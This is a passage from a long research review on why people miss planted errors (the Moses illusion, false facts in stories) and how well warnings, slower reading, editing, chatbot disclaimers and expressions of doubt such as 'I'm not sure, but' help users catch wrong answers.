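Most of that small improvement came from people declining to answer. When the stakes went from nothing to 30 cents, the number of faulty questions that people correctly called unanswerable rose only from 8.75 to 9.13, while "don't know" answers rose from 1.75 to 2.37. "Don't know" answers also rose on the sound questions, from 1.62 to 2.06, and the total number of correct answers did not change. Money made people more cautious but no better at spotting the fault, though caution has some value for a reader who can look something up.

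The wording of the answer options seems to have mattered about as much. In the first payment experiment, the option for faulty questions read "can't say", which some people may have taken to mean "I can't answer this". In the second, it read "This question can't be answered in this form", and the average number of illusions fell from 8.9 to 7.8. This is only a hint, because the two experiments had different participants, but a clearer label is easy to provide.

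Speckmann and Unkelbach conclude that people don't fall for the illusion out of laziness. The stakes were modest, and larger sums might do more. But students who could win or lose 30 cents on every question had good reason to read a dozen words carefully, and they still fell for it nearly eight times out of 20.

### Answering fast, then slowly

People may be willing to check but not take long enough, as the usual explanation of the illusion suggests. Psychologists who distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking have treated "two" as a fast answer that people can correct only by stopping to think. Some evidence supports this explanation. People fall for the illusion more often while doing a second mental task, and those with a larger working memory catch more errors.

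Beucler and colleagues pointed out that none of this proves that people who get the question right started with a wrong answer. They may have seen the fault at once. To find out, the researchers collected a fast answer and a slow answer to every question.

In Experiment 1, 100 Americans answered 20 multiple-choice questions online, 10 sound and 10 faulty. Before each question, they had two seconds to memorize the positions of four crosses in a three-by-three grid. The question then appeared, and they had five seconds to give the first answer that came to mind while keeping the pattern in memory. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and picked out the pattern they had seen. Then the question came back, with no time limit and nothing to memorize, and they answered again. The researchers chose five seconds because a separate group of 50, who answered at their own pace, took 7.2 seconds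 on average to reject a faulty question. They excluded the 18% of trials in which someone missed the deadline or forgot the pattern.

On the sound questions, people were right 89% of the time in a hurry and 92% after reflection. On the faulty questions, their accuracy rose from 20% to 36%. They answered 63% of the faulty questions wrongly both times, answered 19% correctly both times, and corrected a wrong first answer on 17%. On the remaining 1%, they abandoned a right answer. Among participants who got any faulty questions right, an average of 46% of their correct final answers had been correct from the start.

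The extra time helped and, unlike telling people to hunt for errors, did almost no harm. After reflection, people gave up a correct answer on only 2% of the sound questions, so it is unlikely that thinking longer merely made them more suspicious. But they corrected only about one in five of their wrong first answers.

Much of the gain may also come from removing the artificial time pressure. People who answered in a rush and then had a second look ended up with 65% of all the questions right, compared with 64% for the 50 people who answered once at their own pace. The researchers ran this comparison to check that people weren't sticking to their first answers for the sake of consistency, but it also shows that answering twice brought people no further than ordinary unhurried reading.

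Experiment 2 made the task harder for 100 new people, with a four-second deadline and five dots to remember in a four-by-four grid. First answers to faulty questions got worse, but final answers were about the same as before. This time only 28% of correct final answers followed a correct first answer. Correct first answers in the easier version may therefore have depended partly on quick deliberation, which Beucler and colleagues admit no deadline can exclude completely.

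In Experiment 3, 200 people gave fast answers to one set of questions and slow answers to another, and were told to think as deeply as possible before giving the slow ones. Half the people got the usual impostors and half got weaker ones, such as Goliath instead of Moses.

| Experiment | Faulty questions right, in a hurry | Faulty questions right, unhurried | Confidence when wrong on a faulty question | Confidence when right on a sound question |
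|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 36% | 72 | 90 |
| 2 | 13% | 34% | 71 | 87 |
| 3, Moses | 14% | 30% | 74 | 89 |
| 3, Goliath | 29% | 47% | 73 | 89 |

The confidence ratings come from people answering in a hurry. Putting Goliath in charge of the Ark instead of Moses helped people notice the error about as much as removing the deadline and the memory task. Even with both advantages, people missed more than half of the errors, including some with Goliath.

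### What people do with their doubts

The last two columns of the table show the drop in confidence. People who fell for a faulty question were 15 to 18 points less confident in their answers than people who answered a sound one correctly, even with only a few seconds to think. Beucler and colleagues take this to mean that two ideas compete from the start. The question calls up both "two" and Noah, and the stronger idea decides the first answer while the weaker one remains as doubt.

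A remedy could perhaps use that doubt by asking people how sure they are and sending them back to the question when they hesitate. One difficulty is that people who make the mistake are still more than 70% sure of their answer. This also helps to explain why payment did so little. When a right answer wins as much as a wrong one loses, skipping a question makes sense only for someone who thinks their chance of being right is below one half, and most people who answer "two" don't think that.

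The other difficulty is that the people who need the least help feel the most doubt. In Experiment 1, people were far less confident in the wrong first answers they went on to correct than in those they kept. For the wrong answers they kept, the drop in confidence was small, and it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07) once the researchers left out "don't know" answers. In Experiments 1 and 3, but not in Experiment 2, people were also more confident in their mistakes on the questions that fooled the most people.

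If catching an error depends on the strength of the right idea, firm knowledge should protect people better than extra time does. The evidence is mixed. Experts fall for the Moses illusion less often in their own field, but in Reder and Kusbit's experiments, studying the relevant facts shortly beforehand made almost no difference. Beucler and colleagues add that the illusion is harder to train away than a reasoning error. Someone who has solved the bat-and-ball puzzle can use the same method on every puzzle like it, but spotting a false detail requires searching memory for a different fact each time.

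Forcing people to slow down might still help. Participants in these experiments chose how long to spend on the slow answer. In Experiment 3, even when told to think as deeply as possible, they spent an average of only 6.3 seconds on the faulty questions they got right. Researchers have also tested whole stories presented at a pace that readers can't speed up.

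## Errors planted in stories: warnings, slower reading, red print and sentence-by-sentence checks

Unlike people taking a Moses test, story readers aren't watching for tricks or trying to answer a question correctly, so they have less reason to check the text. Elizabeth Marsh, a psychologist at Duke University, and her colleagues have studied what these readers learn from errors in stories. They plant false facts in short stories, then give readers a general knowledge test a few minutes later. They mainly count the errors readers learn, rather than those they notice while reading.

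### What readers take from a story

The method goes back to *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003). Each planted fact comes in three versions. In the true version, a character might dream of crossing the Pacific, the world's largest ocean. In the false version, he wants to cross the Atlantic and calls it the largest, and in the neutral version he mentions the largest ocean without naming it. Readers are later asked which ocean is the largest. Some people would answer "the Atlantic" without having read any story, so the error rate after the neutral version serves as a baseline. Subtracting it from the error rate after the false version gives the errors learned from the story. Different readers get different versions of the same fact, so an unusually hard fact can't distort the comparison.

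Houghton, Poirier and Klin (2022) used a typical procedure in *Credible narrators and misinformed readers*. Their 72 students read two stories with 12 planted facts each. After each story they spent five minutes putting digits or letters in order, to clear the story from immediate memory, and then took a test. Of the 52 test questions, 28 were unrelated to the stories. Students were told to leave a question blank rather than guess, and they left about 42% blank, so many of the false answers in such a test are probably sincere.

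Knowing the right answer gives readers little protection, as Fazio, Barber and colleagues showed in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, the experiment with a quiz two weeks before the stories. Houghton and colleagues also mention that readers in the 2003 experiments could often say correctly that an answer had been in the story, yet believed they had already known it. They believed this even when the answer was false and they were unlikely to have met it anywhere else.

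### Warnings and easier prose

In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Lisa Fazio first tried warning students that the stories contained errors. The students relied on the stories just as much, whether the warning came before or after they read. A warning given afterward can't change how they read the story, and one given beforehand works only if they still have it in mind when they reach an error.

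The warned readers may have meant to check for errors but been too busy following the plot. To test this, Marsh and Fazio ran a second experiment in which they warned everyone and varied the difficulty of the prose. Some students read stories written for 12-year-olds, and others read versions for pupils at the end of secondary school. The easier stories should have left more attention for checking, but they did not reduce learned errors either.

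More pointed warnings seem to work better. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) covers a related problem, in which people keep using information after its source has withdrawn it. People who first read a detailed account of this tendency relied on the withdrawn information less, though they still relied on it somewhat. A general reminder that facts often go unchecked had less effect. Houghton and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Nikita Salovich and David Rapp asked people to reflect on their own susceptibility to false information before reading the stories. Those readers picked up fewer errors. Both warnings may have worked because they were about the reader's own weakness rather than the quality of the text, but two experiments on different tasks are weak evidence.

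### Slower stories and red print

Fazio and Marsh next gave readers more time, but Houghton and colleagues report that people who got the stories at a slower pace gave more of the false answers on the later test. Reading the stories several times did not help either. A slower pace often does reduce other kinds of false memory, because people can use the extra seconds to check whether they really saw or heard something.

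This seems to conflict with the experiments of Beucler and colleagues, in which unlimited time improved answers to Moses questions and did almost no harm to answers to questions without errors. But their participants spent the time on a question they had to answer, while the story readers only had to read.

Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, used red print for some of the phrases that contained facts, so that readers only had to decide whether those phrases were correct, not find them. Readers gave more false answers on a later test when the errors had been in red, even when the errors contradicted facts familiar enough for readers to catch them.

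In that experiment the red print didn't show which phrases were wrong. *Believing Things That Are not True* (Marsh and Yang, 2017) describes an older one in which it did. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked people to read reports of robberies and recommend prison sentences, as a judge would. The participants knew that everything in black was true and everything in red was false, but half of them also had to do a second task as they read. These distracted participants recommended longer sentences when the red statements made the crime sound worse, for example by giving the robber a gun. So readers need attention to spare even when false statements are clearly labelled, which is a worry for anyone who uses colour to mark doubtful passages in an AI answer.

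### Why emphasis can strengthen a false memory

The usual explanation is that the test question calls up both the old association between the largest ocean and the Pacific and the recent memory of a character who wanted to cross the Atlantic. The reader answers with whichever comes to mind more easily, and being recent gives the second memory an advantage. Slower presentation, rereading and red print all strengthen the wrong memory because they give the reader more exposure to the word "Atlantic" and none to "Pacific".

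People would benefit from asking themselves where an answer came from, but they rarely do so without prompting. Marsh and Yang describe an experiment in which students thought up ways to improve their university and came back a week later. Students who were then asked who had come up with each idea seldom claimed another person's as their own, but those asked to produce new ideas often repeated other people's without realizing it. A general knowledge test is like the second task, because people have to give an answer but not its source.

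A study of children gives this account some indirect support. In *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories*, Fazio and Marsh (2008) had early school-aged children listen to stories with true and false facts. Children of all ages answered more questions correctly after hearing the true facts, but only the older children later repeated the false facts, even though they were better at remembering where they had heard something. This makes sense if learning a false fact means storing something new, which older children do better, and it makes forgetting the source an unlikely explanation.

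The explanation also predicts that checking each statement while reading should help. A reader who stops to judge whether the Atlantic is the largest ocean has to bring the Pacific to mind, which strengthens the old memory as the new one forms. The quiz two weeks beforehand did not protect people, and neither did reviewing the correct facts just before reading. Reder and Kusbit had found much the same when people studied the facts before a Moses test.

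Readers learn fewer errors when they are asked to judge the text as they read. In Marsh and Fazio's third experiment (2006), students pressed a key each time they noticed an error, which reduced learned errors but did not eliminate them. According to a summary by Dreyer (2013) in *Research Bulletin*, readers still repeated 5% of the errors they had pointed out themselves. Fazio and Marsh (2008) had people mark whether each sentence contained an error, which also reduced learned errors.

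Readers were also supposed to judge the red phrases, but they could look at them and read on without deciding anything. Eslick and colleagues concluded that readers absorb errors because they fail to check, not because they can't find what needs checking. Requiring a response to every sentence makes it harder to skip the judgment, although people can still answer carelessly.

### Editing the text

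In *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013) asked readers for a more demanding response than pressing a key. Northwestern University students read a 19-page story of about 7,000 words whose characters discuss 16 topics, such as seat belts and toothbrushing. Each reader got eight true claims and eight false ones, for example that frequent brushing causes gum disease. Another group of students had chosen the true version of these claims over the false one 92% of the time, so most readers should already have known the true versions.

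After seven and a half minutes of puzzles, the readers judged whether statements on the same topics were true in everyday life. Mistakes included accepting a false statement and rejecting a true one. In the first experiment, 28 students simply read the story. They misjudged 29.4% of the statements after reading a false claim and 14.5% after reading a true one. Another 28 students, who read an unrelated detective story, also got 14.5% wrong, so the false claims had about doubled the number of mistakes and the true claims had made no difference.

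Rapp and colleagues then gave 28 new students a pencil and asked them to correct anything in the story they thought was inaccurate. The students corrected or commented on only about half of the false claims, 4.25 out of eight on average, but made far fewer mistakes on the test. This group had no comparison group of its own, so the researchers ran a third experiment with 96 students. A third only read, a third corrected errors with a pencil, and a third marked errors with a highlighter without changing anything. The researchers had also cut the arguments the characters gave for their claims, so the students who only read made fewer mistakes than readers had before.

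| What readers did | Readers | Mistakes after a true claim | Mistakes after a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only, first experiment | 28 | 14.5% | 29.4% |
| Corrected the text, second experiment | 28 | 14.1% | 18.5% |
| Read only, third experiment | 32 | 9.4% | 19.5% |
| Corrected the text, third experiment | 32 | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Highlighted errors, third experiment | 32 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

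In the third experiment, correcting the text removed the effect of the false claims with hardly any loss on the true ones, so it did not make readers doubt everything. The case for highlighting is weaker, because it cut mistakes after false claims by seven points but mistakes after true claims were three points higher. With 32 people in each group, it's hard to know whether the three-point difference is real.

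The benefit depended on catching the particular error. In the third experiment, students who corrected errors later got 4.0% of the related statements wrong for false claims they had corrected and 26.8% for those they had missed. For students who used the highlighter, the figures were 2.4% and 22.6%. Part of this gap must arise because people mark the errors they know most about, which they would probably have resisted anyway. But marking must also have helped, because the groups that marked errors made fewer mistakes overall than the group that only read.

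The instruction to check gave no measurable protection against false claims that readers missed. Rapp and colleagues found that people who had missed an error were about as likely to be misled by it as people who had only read the story. A remedy that made readers more sceptical in general should have given some protection against missed errors too.

The marks also show how well readers told false claims from true ones. In the second experiment, readers marked 53% of the false claims and about 15% of the true ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. In the third, the two groups that marked errors caught 66% of the false claims and objected to about 9% of the true ones, for a d′ of about 1.8. The criterion c was about 0.5 both times. These figures are rough because they pool all the readers and because some edits in the second experiment were attempts to improve the style. Still, a likely reason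 for the difference is that the characters in the third experiment no longer argued for what they said. A false claim with a plausible argument behind it is probably harder to catch, and outside the laboratory false claims often come with one.

Students who only read the text took 19 minutes and 41 seconds on average, those with a highlighter took 22 minutes and 53 seconds, and those correcting it took 24 minutes and 8 seconds, almost a quarter longer than those who only read. The benefit remained when the researchers controlled for the extra time, so it did not come from spending longer on the text. The students took part for course credit or $12, so they had good reason to do as they were asked. People reading a long report may not pick up a pencil just because a notice suggests it.

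In a later study with similar material, Salovich, Donovan and colleagues (2020) reported that reading false claims in a story made people less confident in their correct judgments and more confident in their wrong ones. The same pattern has since been found with short vignettes. This matters for any remedy that relies on readers to notice their own doubt and look something up, because exposure to an error seems to weaken their doubt when they are wrong.

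### Whether fiction puts readers off guard

All of these stories were fiction, which may have made the readers less careful. Someone absorbed in a plot sees events as the characters see them and has less attention, and perhaps less inclination, for checking whether a remark about oceans is correct. Novelists also have no duty to get such things right. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* includes an argument for the opposite effect, that readers busy connecting a story's events may be less likely to remember a stray fact that has no bearing on the plot. Rapp and colleagues chose fiction partly because they expected it to make readers more sceptical. Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023), in *Memory of Fictional Information*, point out that psychology had no theory of how people keep fact and fiction apart in memory, so the conflicting predictions aren't surprising.

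Some features of a story do put readers on guard. Rapp and other colleagues found that people picked up fewer errors from stories set in fantastic worlds than from stories with ordinary settings. In the experiments by Houghton and colleagues, the narrator introduced himself either as someone with an excellent memory who had studied hard or as forgetful and irresponsible. Readers repeated less false information from the unreliable narrator and remembered the true facts just as well from both. None of the general warnings worked as well, perhaps because a warning appears once at the top, while the narrator's failings kept coming up throughout the story. In an earlier study by Jesse Sparks and Rapp, a preface describing a character's informant as trustworthy or untrustworthy made no difference in three of four experiments.

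The basic effect also occurs outside fiction. Rapp and colleagues list experiments in which people took false details from factual prose and from films. Houghton and colleagues cite a study in which a narrative was equally persuasive whether it was labelled fiction or news. Single quiz questions can also have this effect, as Bottoms and colleagues showed. The remedies are much less certain to carry over. Rapp and colleagues tested editing on one story and asked for tests with other kinds of text. Readers of a factual report might check more willingly, since they are reading it for the facts, but they might also trust it more.

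Houghton and colleagues describe an experiment by Markus Appel and Tobias Richter in which a story's false claims influenced readers' beliefs more after two weeks than immediately after reading. Marsh and Yang attribute such delayed effects to people forgetting the source of a claim sooner than the claim itself. Marsh's laboratory usually tests people within minutes, so its results may understate how much readers eventually believe.

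### Judging every sentence and still missing contradictions

Checking sentence by sentence reduces learned errors, but it is far from reliable. Singer and colleagues asked readers to judge the consistency of every sentence and warned them in the instructions about contradictions, but the readers still missed nearly half of them. Frick and Schüler added pictures to some of the stories, expecting, for instance, that a drawing of the men's card game would help readers notice the later switch to chess.

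In the first of their experiments, 180 people read 20 stories of about 16 sentences each, half of which contained one contradiction. They first saw a sample story with its contradiction marked and explained. About 70 words on another subject separated the two conflicting statements. Readers caught 56% of the contradictions in stories without pictures and 58% in stories with them. They objected to only 4% or 5% of the matching sentences that contained no contradiction. This gives a d′ of about 1.8 without pictures and a criterion of about 0.75, so readers could tell contradictions from consistent sentences reasonably well but were reluctant to object.

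That reluctance was sensible, because only about three sentences in 100 contradicted anything, all of the practice stories were consistent, and readers had to answer after every sentence. The average reader still raised around four or five false alarms on the 300 or so consistent sentences, while catching between five and six of the ten contradictions. Nearly half of the objections were mistaken, even from careful readers.

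Other causes could explain some of the apparent misses, but probably not many. Readers who supposed that the men played both cards and chess would have seen no contradiction, but when Frick and Schüler later asked which game it had been, only about one answer in ten was "both", and most people named the game they had read about first. Seven people had pressed the "consistent" key for every sentence, but leaving them out would raise the detection rate only from about 57% to 59%. Readers also seldom noticed the problem one sentence late, objecting to the next sentence in only about 5% of the contradictory stories.

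In the other two experiments, the researchers put the first half of the contradiction only in the picture for some stories. The text mentioned just "a game", the picture showed cards, and a later sentence mentioned chess. For comparison, other stories had the same wording but no picture, and so no contradiction.

| | Second experiment (276 people) | Third experiment (233 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction within the text, no picture | 62% | 65% |
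| Contradiction within the text, also shown in a picture | 61% | 68% |
| Contradiction between picture and text only | 42% | 56% |
| No contradiction ("a game", then chess) | 25% | 27% |

The figures are the shares of sentences that people called inconsistent. As in the first experiment, a picture that repeated the text did not help. Contradictions between picture and text were harder to catch than those within the text. The bottom row shows that a quarter of readers objected even when nothing was wrong, which makes the result look worse. By the same rough calculation as before, d′ for these contradictions was only about 0.5 in the second experiment.

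It rose to about 0.8 in the third experiment, where Frick and Schüler's main change was to add a second sample story to the instructions. In that story a picture contradicted a later sentence, and the instructions explained the contradiction. Detection went up by 14 points and false alarms by only two. The example may not account for all of the improvement, because the participants were different people and those in the second experiment had just finished another, unrelated study. Still, a warning that showed readers the exact kind of error to expect seems to have helped them find it, unlike the general warnings before Marsh and Fazio's stories.

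## Warnings on chatbot answers: standing disclaimers and "I'm not sure, but"

Most chatbot warnings are general notices that there may be errors, with no indication of where. Warnings of this kind did not help Marsh and Fazio's story readers. Some experiments have put the warning inside the answer, either as an opening phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" or as a closing reminder to check.

### The line under the chat box

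Google's Gemini displays the line "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it" on its chat page. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, a page of design examples, has a screenshot of it from January 2025, and BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* calls it a persistent footnote. Microsoft puts a similar notice in its own writing assistant, according to its page *Copilot in Word*. Both Microsoft pages say that measures against overreliance can backfire and advise designers to test them on users.

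ChatGPT's warnings have become shorter. *Appendix 2*, an online supplement, has screenshots from when ChatGPT was a "free research preview" and new users clicked through several screens, one of which warned of "incorrect or misleading information" and offensive content. By May 2023 every page carried the line "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT should include inline tips*, called this line clearly inadequate after a lawyer had submitted invented cases from ChatGPT to a court. *Caveat Lector* (2024), on language models in legal practice, quotes a later version: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." This version at least tells people what to do, although *Caveat Lector* assumes most will ignore it.

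The companies' help pages are blunter. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* advises people to treat ChatGPT as "a first draft, not a final source" and warns that "Confidence isn't reliability". Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* tells users not to rely on Claude as a "singular source of truth", and Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* advises against using Gemini's answers as medical, legal or financial advice. But people see these warnings only if they open the pages, which they probably do mostly after something has gone wrong.

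Some warnings may soon become milder. Microsoft's terms of use for Copilot, last updated in October 2025, described it as "for entertainment purposes only", which TechSpot noted was a poor fit for a product Microsoft was building into Windows and its office software. According to TechBriefly's *Microsoft faces backlash over Copilot warning in its own terms* (2026), the company called the phrase "legacy language" and promised to change it. However, few users will have read this warning, because it appears in contract terms.

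### Whether the line changes what people think

*Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments with AI-written texts on scientific subjects. The type of disclaimer had no effect on how people judged the text. In one experiment, people found a text just as credible after reading about AI's limitations as after reading about its strengths.

Todkar's *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a smaller study, points the same way. It asked 52 people to rate short paragraphs of advice about money, health or AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and the others had one in small type or bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. People generally trusted the paragraphs (3.94 on a scale from 1 to 5), and the position of the disclaimer made no significant difference to how much they said it had influenced them.

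That last measure is doubtful, because people also rated the influence of "the disclaimer" on paragraphs that had none. Those paragraphs scored 3.12, and the highest-scoring version, the bold one, scored 3.40, so the ratings mostly reflected something other than the disclaimer.

Todkar also suggests that a warning can increase trust, since one participant said that the AI seemed aware of its limitations and was therefore more believable. This is possible, but the evidence is only a few comments. Neither study planted errors to see whether people would catch them, so neither can show whether a disclaimer helps people who are given a wrong answer.

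### Why the same warning on every answer can't point to the errors

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. A disclaimer under the chat box applies to all 1,000, so an answer shown with it still has a 10% chance of being wrong. Suppose instead that the chatbot attaches a warning to 60 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. Of the 150 answers with a warning, 40% are wrong, compared with fewer than 5% of the rest.

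Consider a user who can't judge the answers unaided but can look them up.

| | Answers looked up | Errors found | Look-ups per error found | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, user looks up one answer in ten | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Standing line, user looks up three in ten | 300 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Selective warning, user looks up every marked answer | 150 | 60 | 2.5 | 1.53 |

The standing disclaimer triples the errors found, but only by tripling the amount of checking. The user is more cautious but no better at choosing what to check, so sensitivity (d′) stays at zero. With the selective warning, the user finds twice as many errors with half the look-ups, because the warning carries information about which answers are wrong.

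*What large language models know and what people think they know* makes a similar distinction. Its "calibration gap" is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. Its "discrimination gap" is the difference between how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. A standing disclaimer could narrow the calibration gap by making people a little less confident in every answer, but it can't help them pick out the wrong ones.

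A standing disclaimer can still help indirectly. If it makes people reread the answer, compare it with what they know or open the sources, they may find the errors themselves. Experiments can test whether this happens.

### A disclaimer, highlighted words and a missing conclusion

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a disclaimer against two more elaborate remedies. The researchers recruited 400 Americans online and gave each of them two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. They also asked each person to estimate the number of chickpeas in one photographed jar and jellybeans in another. People answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, OpenAI's best model at the time, and answered again. The researchers had prepared right and wrong advice and chose at random which to show. Correct answers earned a small bonus.

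One group saw the plain advice. For another, the advice ended with a sentence beginning "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third group saw the model's less certain words in red or pink, based on token probability, the probability the model gave each word when producing it. A fourth saw the reasoning without the conclusion and had to work out which answer it supported.

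Bo and colleagues counted only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The table gives their results for the logic questions, plus d′ and the criterion c, calculated here from the group averages with resisting wrong advice counted as a hit.

| Logic questions | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
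| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Conclusion left out | 58% | 63% | 0.53 | −0.06 |

All three remedies made people follow less of the wrong advice. Highlighting and the missing conclusion also made them follow less of the right advice, though these drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer made them follow more of the right advice. Neither of the disclaimer's two effects was convincing alone (p = 0.2 and p = 0.05), but the ratio of how often people followed right advice to how often they followed wrong advice rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04).

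This result is surprising for the simplest of the three remedies, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers made 36 such comparisons across the two tasks without correcting for their number, so one or two would be expected to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. The disclaimer also didn't lead to significantly more correct answers. Across all groups, people got 36.0% of the logic questions right alone and 46.1% after the advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or the model had it.

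On the jars, the disclaimer had the effect the calculation predicts. The researchers counted advice as good if it was closer to the truth than the person's own first guess. If following advice means moving more than halfway towards it, people who saw plain advice followed 80% of the good advice and resisted 39% of the bad. With the disclaimer, they followed 74% and resisted 47%. Sensitivity was almost the same (d′ of 0.56 and 0.57), while the criterion fell from 0.56 to 0.36, so people had only become more reluctant to take advice of either kind. When the final step of the calculation was left out, people followed 45% of the good advice and 45% of the bad, so they did not distinguish between the two.

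Until someone repeats the experiment, chance explains the difference between the tasks at least as well as people's ability to check the advice does. People can reread a logic question and test the argument against it, but they can't count the chickpeas hidden in the middle of a jar. However, those who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as those who didn't, and we would expect them to have taken longer if it had sent them back to the question.

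The disclaimer took people little extra time, whereas leaving out the conclusion nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice about the jars, relative to the time they had spent on their first guess. All three remedies made people rate the advice as less helpful, but only the highlighting also made them rate it as less accurate and say it had given them less confidence.

On the logic questions, people generally gained more confidence after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice than after deciding correctly. In the disclaimer group alone, people who had followed wrong advice gained less confidence than people who had followed correct advice. This sort of doubt might lead someone to check an answer later, but the experiment didn't give participants the chance to do so.

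### Answers that begin with doubt

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, put an expression of doubt at the start of the answer. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer from memory. They could use any source, including the internet. For each question, most of them also saw an answer with links from a fictional search assistant. The researchers adapted these answers from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong.

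A control group of 104 saw all the answers in their usual confident form. In a group of 92, half the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In a group of 94, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The remaining 114 people saw no AI answers. The researchers chose at random which answers expressed doubt, so these answers were as likely to be right as the confident ones.

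People agreed with 80.9% of the AI's answers in the control group, 77.6% with impersonal doubt and 74.8% with first-person doubt. Their own answers were right 63.9%, 67.9% and 72.8% of the time, in the same order. Only the differences between first-person doubt and the control group were statistically significant. People who saw no AI answers did best, with 74.2% right. They took about a minute and a half per question, while the control group took just over two minutes.

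In this last comparison, the assistant was wrong half the time. When it was right, the control group answered correctly 88.5% of the time, compared with 77.9% for people without AI. When it was wrong, the control group answered correctly 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without AI. By the break-even formula used earlier for fonts, the assistant would have helped on balance if fewer than about a quarter of its answers had been wrong.

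The researchers also split the results by whether the answer was right and whether it began with an expression of doubt. The table adds d′ and c to their estimates, again counting disagreement with a wrong answer as a hit.

| | People right when the AI was right | People right when the AI was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 88.5% | 33.0% | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| First-person group, confident answers | 92.2% | 43.6% | 1.26 | 0.79 |
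| First-person group, doubtful answers | 89.2% | 52.0% | 1.29 | 0.59 |
| Impersonal group, confident answers | 94.8% | 32.8% | 1.18 | 1.04 |
| Impersonal group, doubtful answers | 83.1% | 48.0% | 0.91 | 0.50 |

In both groups, expressions of doubt made people readier to disagree, whether or not the answer was wrong. In the first-person group, d′ was the same for doubtful and confident answers, and in the impersonal group it was lower for doubtful ones. A warning that varies from answer to answer is therefore better than a standing disclaimer only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

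The first-person group did better than the control group even on the confident answers, which is harder to explain. Perhaps seeing the assistant hedge on some questions made people check the others too. They were free to do so, whereas Bo and colleagues had asked their participants not to consult other sources. People in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the questions with doubtful answers and 23.0% of those with confident answers. If this explanation is right, the doubt improved people's answers by leading them to look for better evidence, and it would help much less where they had no other sources. But the split by right and wrong answers was exploratory, and the estimates come from separate statistical models, so small differences in the table mean little.

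Self-reports of checking also call for some caution. Participants said they had based 64% to 72% of their answers on their own reading of the linked sources, but they had clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. One participant explained that it was enough for a link's title to agree with the AI's answer.

### When doubt is worth expressing

First-person doubt lowered users' accuracy by three points when the assistant was right and raised it by 8.4 points when it was wrong, so doubt placed at random would help overall only if more than about 26% of the answers were wrong. For impersonal doubt, the threshold is about 43%. If an assistant is wrong once in 20 answers, hedging at random would slightly lower its users' accuracy, and impersonal hedging would lower it more.

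Expressing doubt mainly on wrong answers would work better, but it is not clear that chatbots could do this. Kim and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which language models' expressions of doubt and confidence matched their accuracy poorly. Newer models may well be better at it. Even then, many people would ignore the doubt, since people who saw a wrong answer with first-person doubt still agreed with it 48% of the time.

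The first-person version worked better, but people who saw it were less willing to use the assistant. On a five-point scale of willingness, the first-person group averaged 2.91, the control group 3.25 and the impersonal group 3.36. One participant found the assistant too "non-committal" to trust. All three groups had similar opinions of its competence and honesty, so admitting doubt did not make the assistant seem more trustworthy, contrary to Todkar's suggestion.

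The 186 people who had seen the assistant express doubt were asked why it did so, and 102 thought it had been unable to answer that particular question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was avoiding blame or trying to seem thoughtful and human. Someone who reads "I'm not sure" as a legal precaution has little reason to look anything up, and most people probably read the disclaimer under the chat box that way.

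### Getting used to the warning

All of these experiments were short. Participants saw four pieces of advice in Bo and colleagues' experiment and eight answers in Kim and colleagues', whereas a regular chatbot user may see the same warning thousands of times. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that users can become desensitized to disclaimers, citing a 2023 document by OpenAI, but gives no measurements. Todkar attributes the weak effect of disclaimers partly to "banner blindness", the habit of overlooking whatever always appears in the same place. The evidence for this is a 0.01-point difference between two ratings in a survey that each person took once.

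Bo and colleagues also did not test whether a disclaimer loses its effect with repetition, but they expect it to, and they call this alarm fatigue. They suspect that a fixed disclaimer works best for newcomers and occasional users. They suggest varying the reminder and making it part of the conversation, which had some success in an experiment with a chatbot tutor in a university class, or showing it only where errors are especially likely.

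People will probably stop responding to a standing disclaimer even if they still notice it, because they learn, correctly, that checking rarely turns up an error. If a chatbot is wrong once in 20 answers, someone who checks every answer has a 60% chance of finding no errors in the first ten (0.95^10). At one error in 100, the chance is 90%. As chatbots improve, checking will turn up errors less often, and users will have even less reason to respond to the same disclaimer.

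## Highlighting likely errors: a car-choice experiment and a field test at Accenture

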